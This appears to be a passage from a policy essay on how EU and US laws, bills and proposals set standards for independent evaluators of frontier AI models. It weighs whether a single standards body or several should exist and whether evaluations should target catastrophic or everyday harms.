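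The AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose systemic risk, but there were no standards for these evaluations when the EU adopted it. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed that a group of independent researchers write standards and keep them up to date. The standards would promote internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (how easily other organisations can run the same evaluation on their own equipment).

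The standards body's members would come from universities, civil society, auditing organisations, regulators and governments. The proposal suggests placing it within one of two groups created by the AI Act. One is the scientific panel, whose members must be independent of industry. The other is the advisory forum, which could include industry experts and gives CEN a permanent seat. CEN has a cooperation agreement with ISO, so the forum's work might end up in international standards.

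The taskforce would update its standards about once a year, or sooner after a serious warning. It would also approve evaluators and audit the methods and results of evaluations, including those by the EU's AI Office. Developers would agree to give the taskforce versions of their models without safeguards and to disclose how many hours their staff had spent on each evaluation, which would help it judge whether a score of 43 reflected a weak model or a weak attempt at elicitation.

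The taskforce would get its legal authority from the AI Office, which can ask a developer to reduce a model's risks, remove the model from the market or, in extreme cases, impose a fine. The taskforce's standards might also spread beyond Europe. Paskov and colleagues cite projections that put the EU's share of the AI market at 15% to 22%, which may be enough to persuade developers to follow EU rules elsewhere.

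Paskov and colleagues also list ways the taskforce could fail. It might not match industry salaries, and strict hiring rules could exclude the researchers it needs. Seeking consensus could slow it down, so Paskov and colleagues would let it design its own procedures. New requirements could discourage people from becoming evaluators, and official standards could make the public think the risks are under control. This last problem would be difficult to detect because it is hard to measure whether the standards work.

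The proposal would also have the taskforce write the standards, choose who applies them and audit the results, which are duties that are safer kept separate. Members from auditing organisations could end up approving or rejecting their competitors.

### What the EU asks of outside evaluators

The EU has since built some of the pieces. In a call for members of the scientific panel, the European Commission (2025) offered renewable 24-month terms and required experts to serve in a personal capacity. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that evaluators had reviewed one another's work at a workshop, to inform a future law on how to conduct evaluations under the Act.

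The AI Office is also developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, says evaluators should know both the risk in question and how to evaluate it, and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

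A high score would not be evidence that an evaluator's tests are valid. The EU's code of practice requires valid evaluations, so the AI Office will eventually need a way to check evaluators' methods as well as the evaluators themselves.

### The American laws and bills

American legislators have focused on who may evaluate AI and who must have their AI evaluated, and left most of the detail about methods for later.

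| Law or bill | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who approves evaluators? | What happens about methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | No | The state's Government Operations Agency | Applicants list their methods; the agency has no explicit duty to test them |
| California AB 1405 (enacted September 2026) | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The same agency keeps the register | The rules mainly concern auditors' conduct and independence |
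| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large developers | No named body | Auditors describe the methods they used |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (passed May 2026) | No | The state's Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | IVOs assess systems against standards set by the state |
| Great American AI Act (federal discussion draft, June 2026) | Yes, twice a year for large developers | CAISI | CAISI would set standards of practice for IVOs |
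| FRONTIER Act (introduced in Congress, July 2026) | Yes, twice a year for very large developers | The Department of Commerce | CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards |

California's SB 813 changed a great deal before it passed. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an early version gave companies immunity from civil claims over harm caused by an AI model if an approved private body had certified the model. This would have given companies a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. By June 2026 the bill instead created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, with members from AI companies, academia, civil society, labour and state government.

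The enacted law has neither the immunity nor the commission. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028, so the first approvals may come after that. Developers don't have to use an IVO, but those that do can pay it directly at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm caused by the model, a court can consider an audit done to an identified standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

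Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they plan to use. The agency could use this rule to ask for a validation study of each one, or a statement that none exists, but it could also accept the list without checking whether the listed items work.

From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits covered by AB 1405, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, a situation AEF-1's checklist doesn't cover. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit. Covered audits concern the internal controls needed to comply with state law, so an evaluator that only ran the developer's 100 tasks might not have to register.

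Illinois is the only state so far to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Auditors assess a developer's compliance and internal controls, state officials can read their reports, and the developer publishes a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

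These audits check whether a developer complied, not whether its model is dangerous. If the developer in our example had promised safeguards at a score of 50 and its model scored 43, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer had kept its promise, even if 30 of the tasks were broken. Under the law, auditors are supposed to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. But in a letter on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures.

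Connecticut's pilot gives companies a different incentive to volunteer for verification. According to Kalkar and colleagues, they can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases.

The two federal proposals would go further than any state. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would have CAISI license IVOs, review their results and refer problems to the Attorney General. CAISI would also keep doing its own evaluations, so it would license organisations that do similar work. The draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would reduce the legal risk of careless work. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the bill's auditing and data-sharing requirements.

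The FRONTIER Act followed in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee IVOs, and developers that broke the reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. Both Acts are still proposals.

None of the enacted laws appears to require evidence that an evaluator's method supports the claims based on it. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 comes closer. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, an IVO would need sufficiently rigorous methods to get a licence and could lose the licence if those methods became obsolete. The state's attorney general would grant the licences, but that office is unlikely to have the specialists needed to judge whether a method is rigorous or obsolete.

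### The companies' voluntary pledge

Kalkar and colleagues criticise a "voluntary accord" that leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed. They regard it as self-regulation, with the same weakness that credit ratings had before 2008. The accord seems to be the pledge that six companies made in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

The pledge has some value because it applies now, while Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. But it is voluntary, so a company can still replace an evaluator it dislikes, and it can keep its promise to work with an outsider through a shallow review. The pledge would be more useful if each company said in advance which methods its evaluator would use and what evidence supports them.

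### One body or several

Business groups objected to the commission in an earlier version of California's bill, arguing that its seven members could not know enough about AI in healthcare, finance, transport and every other field. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the state's Chamber of Commerce, which pointed out that established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts in specialised committees. The Assembly committee suggested adding working groups, and the enacted law requires them.

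Some supporters of IVOs also prefer several bodies, but because they want the state to set goals and independent organisations to find the best ways to check whether they are met. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that backed the bill, called this approach flexible and market-based. If one evaluator's methods were poor, a rival could develop better ones, whereas a single official method might stay in place for years because everyone had to use it.

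The argument for a single body is that competing standards make results hard to compare and let developers choose the test that favours them. A developer that could choose among three bodies' tests would have the same advantage as one that reports only its lowest score. If each test had 100 independent tasks, the chance of falsely clearing a model with a true rate of 55% would rise from 13% with one test to about 34% with three. If a regulator instead required clearance from all three bodies, that chance would fall to about 0.2%, but a safer model with a true rate of 45% would wrongly fail at least one test about 45% of the time, up from 18% with one test. The effect of having several bodies therefore depends on who chooses among them and how their verdicts are combined.

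Paskov and colleagues assume that a dedicated body would produce better standards than many uncoordinated exchanges. That seems likely for definitions and reporting, where differences mostly cause confusion. It is less clear for test methods, because laboratories that all use the same protocol can't find its errors by comparing results.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one body writes the rules and others apply them. That body could decide what evidence an evaluation method needs and keep a public list of methods that have it. Several organisations could then develop competing methods, and an independent fund could choose which evaluator tests a given model. Developers would be unable to seek out a more lenient standard, and evaluators could still improve on the listed methods.

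Agreeing on that single body may be harder in the United States than in the EU. California, Illinois and Connecticut already have different rules, and the federal discussion draft would override some state laws on AI governance. Overriding them would reduce duplication, but if Congress did so before CAISI had useful standards, developers could face less scrutiny than they do now.

### Catastrophic risk or everyday use

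Both federal proposals, like the Illinois law, focus on the largest developers and on catastrophic harm. Kalkar and colleagues think this is too narrow. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know how a product will work in their own offices, schools or hospitals, and they can't learn that from a test of the underlying model.

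They also object to letting developers decide which harms count. Anthropic reportedly proposed a bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of an event that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That would exclude a hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of applicants.

Supporters of a narrower focus can reply that everyday mistakes are often reversible and that other institutions already deal with many of them. A rejected applicant may be able to sue, and a hospital has its own regulator, but no court can undo a successful biological attack. Skilled evaluators are also scarce. If 36 organisations could each do ten careful assessments a year, they would cover 360 systems, a tiny share of those in use.

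Kalkar and colleagues accept some of this. They would not require independent verification for every tool, and they think internal tests or existing rules are sometimes enough. The same model might need outside evaluation for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. In a survey they cite, respondents found IVOs most useful where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was inadequate.

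It makes sense to start compulsory evaluations with severe risks while there are so few evaluators. Validation studies could instead start with everyday uses, where researchers can compare a model's scores with its results in practice, which they can't do for attacks that kill thousands of people. If a company uses the developer's model to maintain software, for example, it can count how many of the model's fixes its engineers later reverse. Researchers could collect this figure for several models and see whether those with higher scores on the 100 tasks have fewer fixes reversed.

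A standards body would need data from both developers, who know how a model was built, and customers, who know how people use it. Getting that data may be difficult. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about an automated system and couldn't give the state auditor complete and timely records. The body's findings about one kind of task would also apply only partly to others, because a test that predicts good maintenance work may be a poor predictor of skill at attacking networks.

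### Whether the experts think too much alike

A standards body will probably recruit from a small group, whatever its form. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology who warn that evaluators' close ties to developers' employees could create an ideological "monoculture". Even honest, financially independent evaluators could all overlook the same problem. For example, if they all learned to test models with short, self-contained tasks, they might all fail to ask whether 100 such tasks represent a software engineer's job.

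The rules for choosing members can make this worse. SB 813 requires its working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, the two groups whose shared outlook worries the critics. It allows other members but doesn't require them. The AI Office chose workshop participants partly for their experience evaluating models, so evaluators helped shape the rules that apply to them.

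The usual reply is that few other people have the skills. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and Paskov and colleagues worry that a ban on researchers with industry ties would leave their taskforce short of talent. There is some truth in this, because someone who has never tried to get a new model to perform at its best will struggle to tell whether another evaluator did it well.

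A standards body can use insiders' knowledge without letting them make the final decision. Paskov and colleagues would let industry experts advise the taskforce even if they couldn't join it. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies comment on the specification for an evaluation but not vote on who carries it out. They also want evaluators to disclose value judgments and leave a record that others can challenge, since an expert can be biased without knowing it.

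The shortage is also less severe for validation than for testing. Statisticians, exam designers and forensic scientists have spent decades checking whether tests measure what they should, and most have no ties to AI companies. A panel judging the developer's 100 tasks might need two people who have tested frontier models, but its other members could be a statistician, a specialist in setting pass marks, and a few engineers who maintain large programs.
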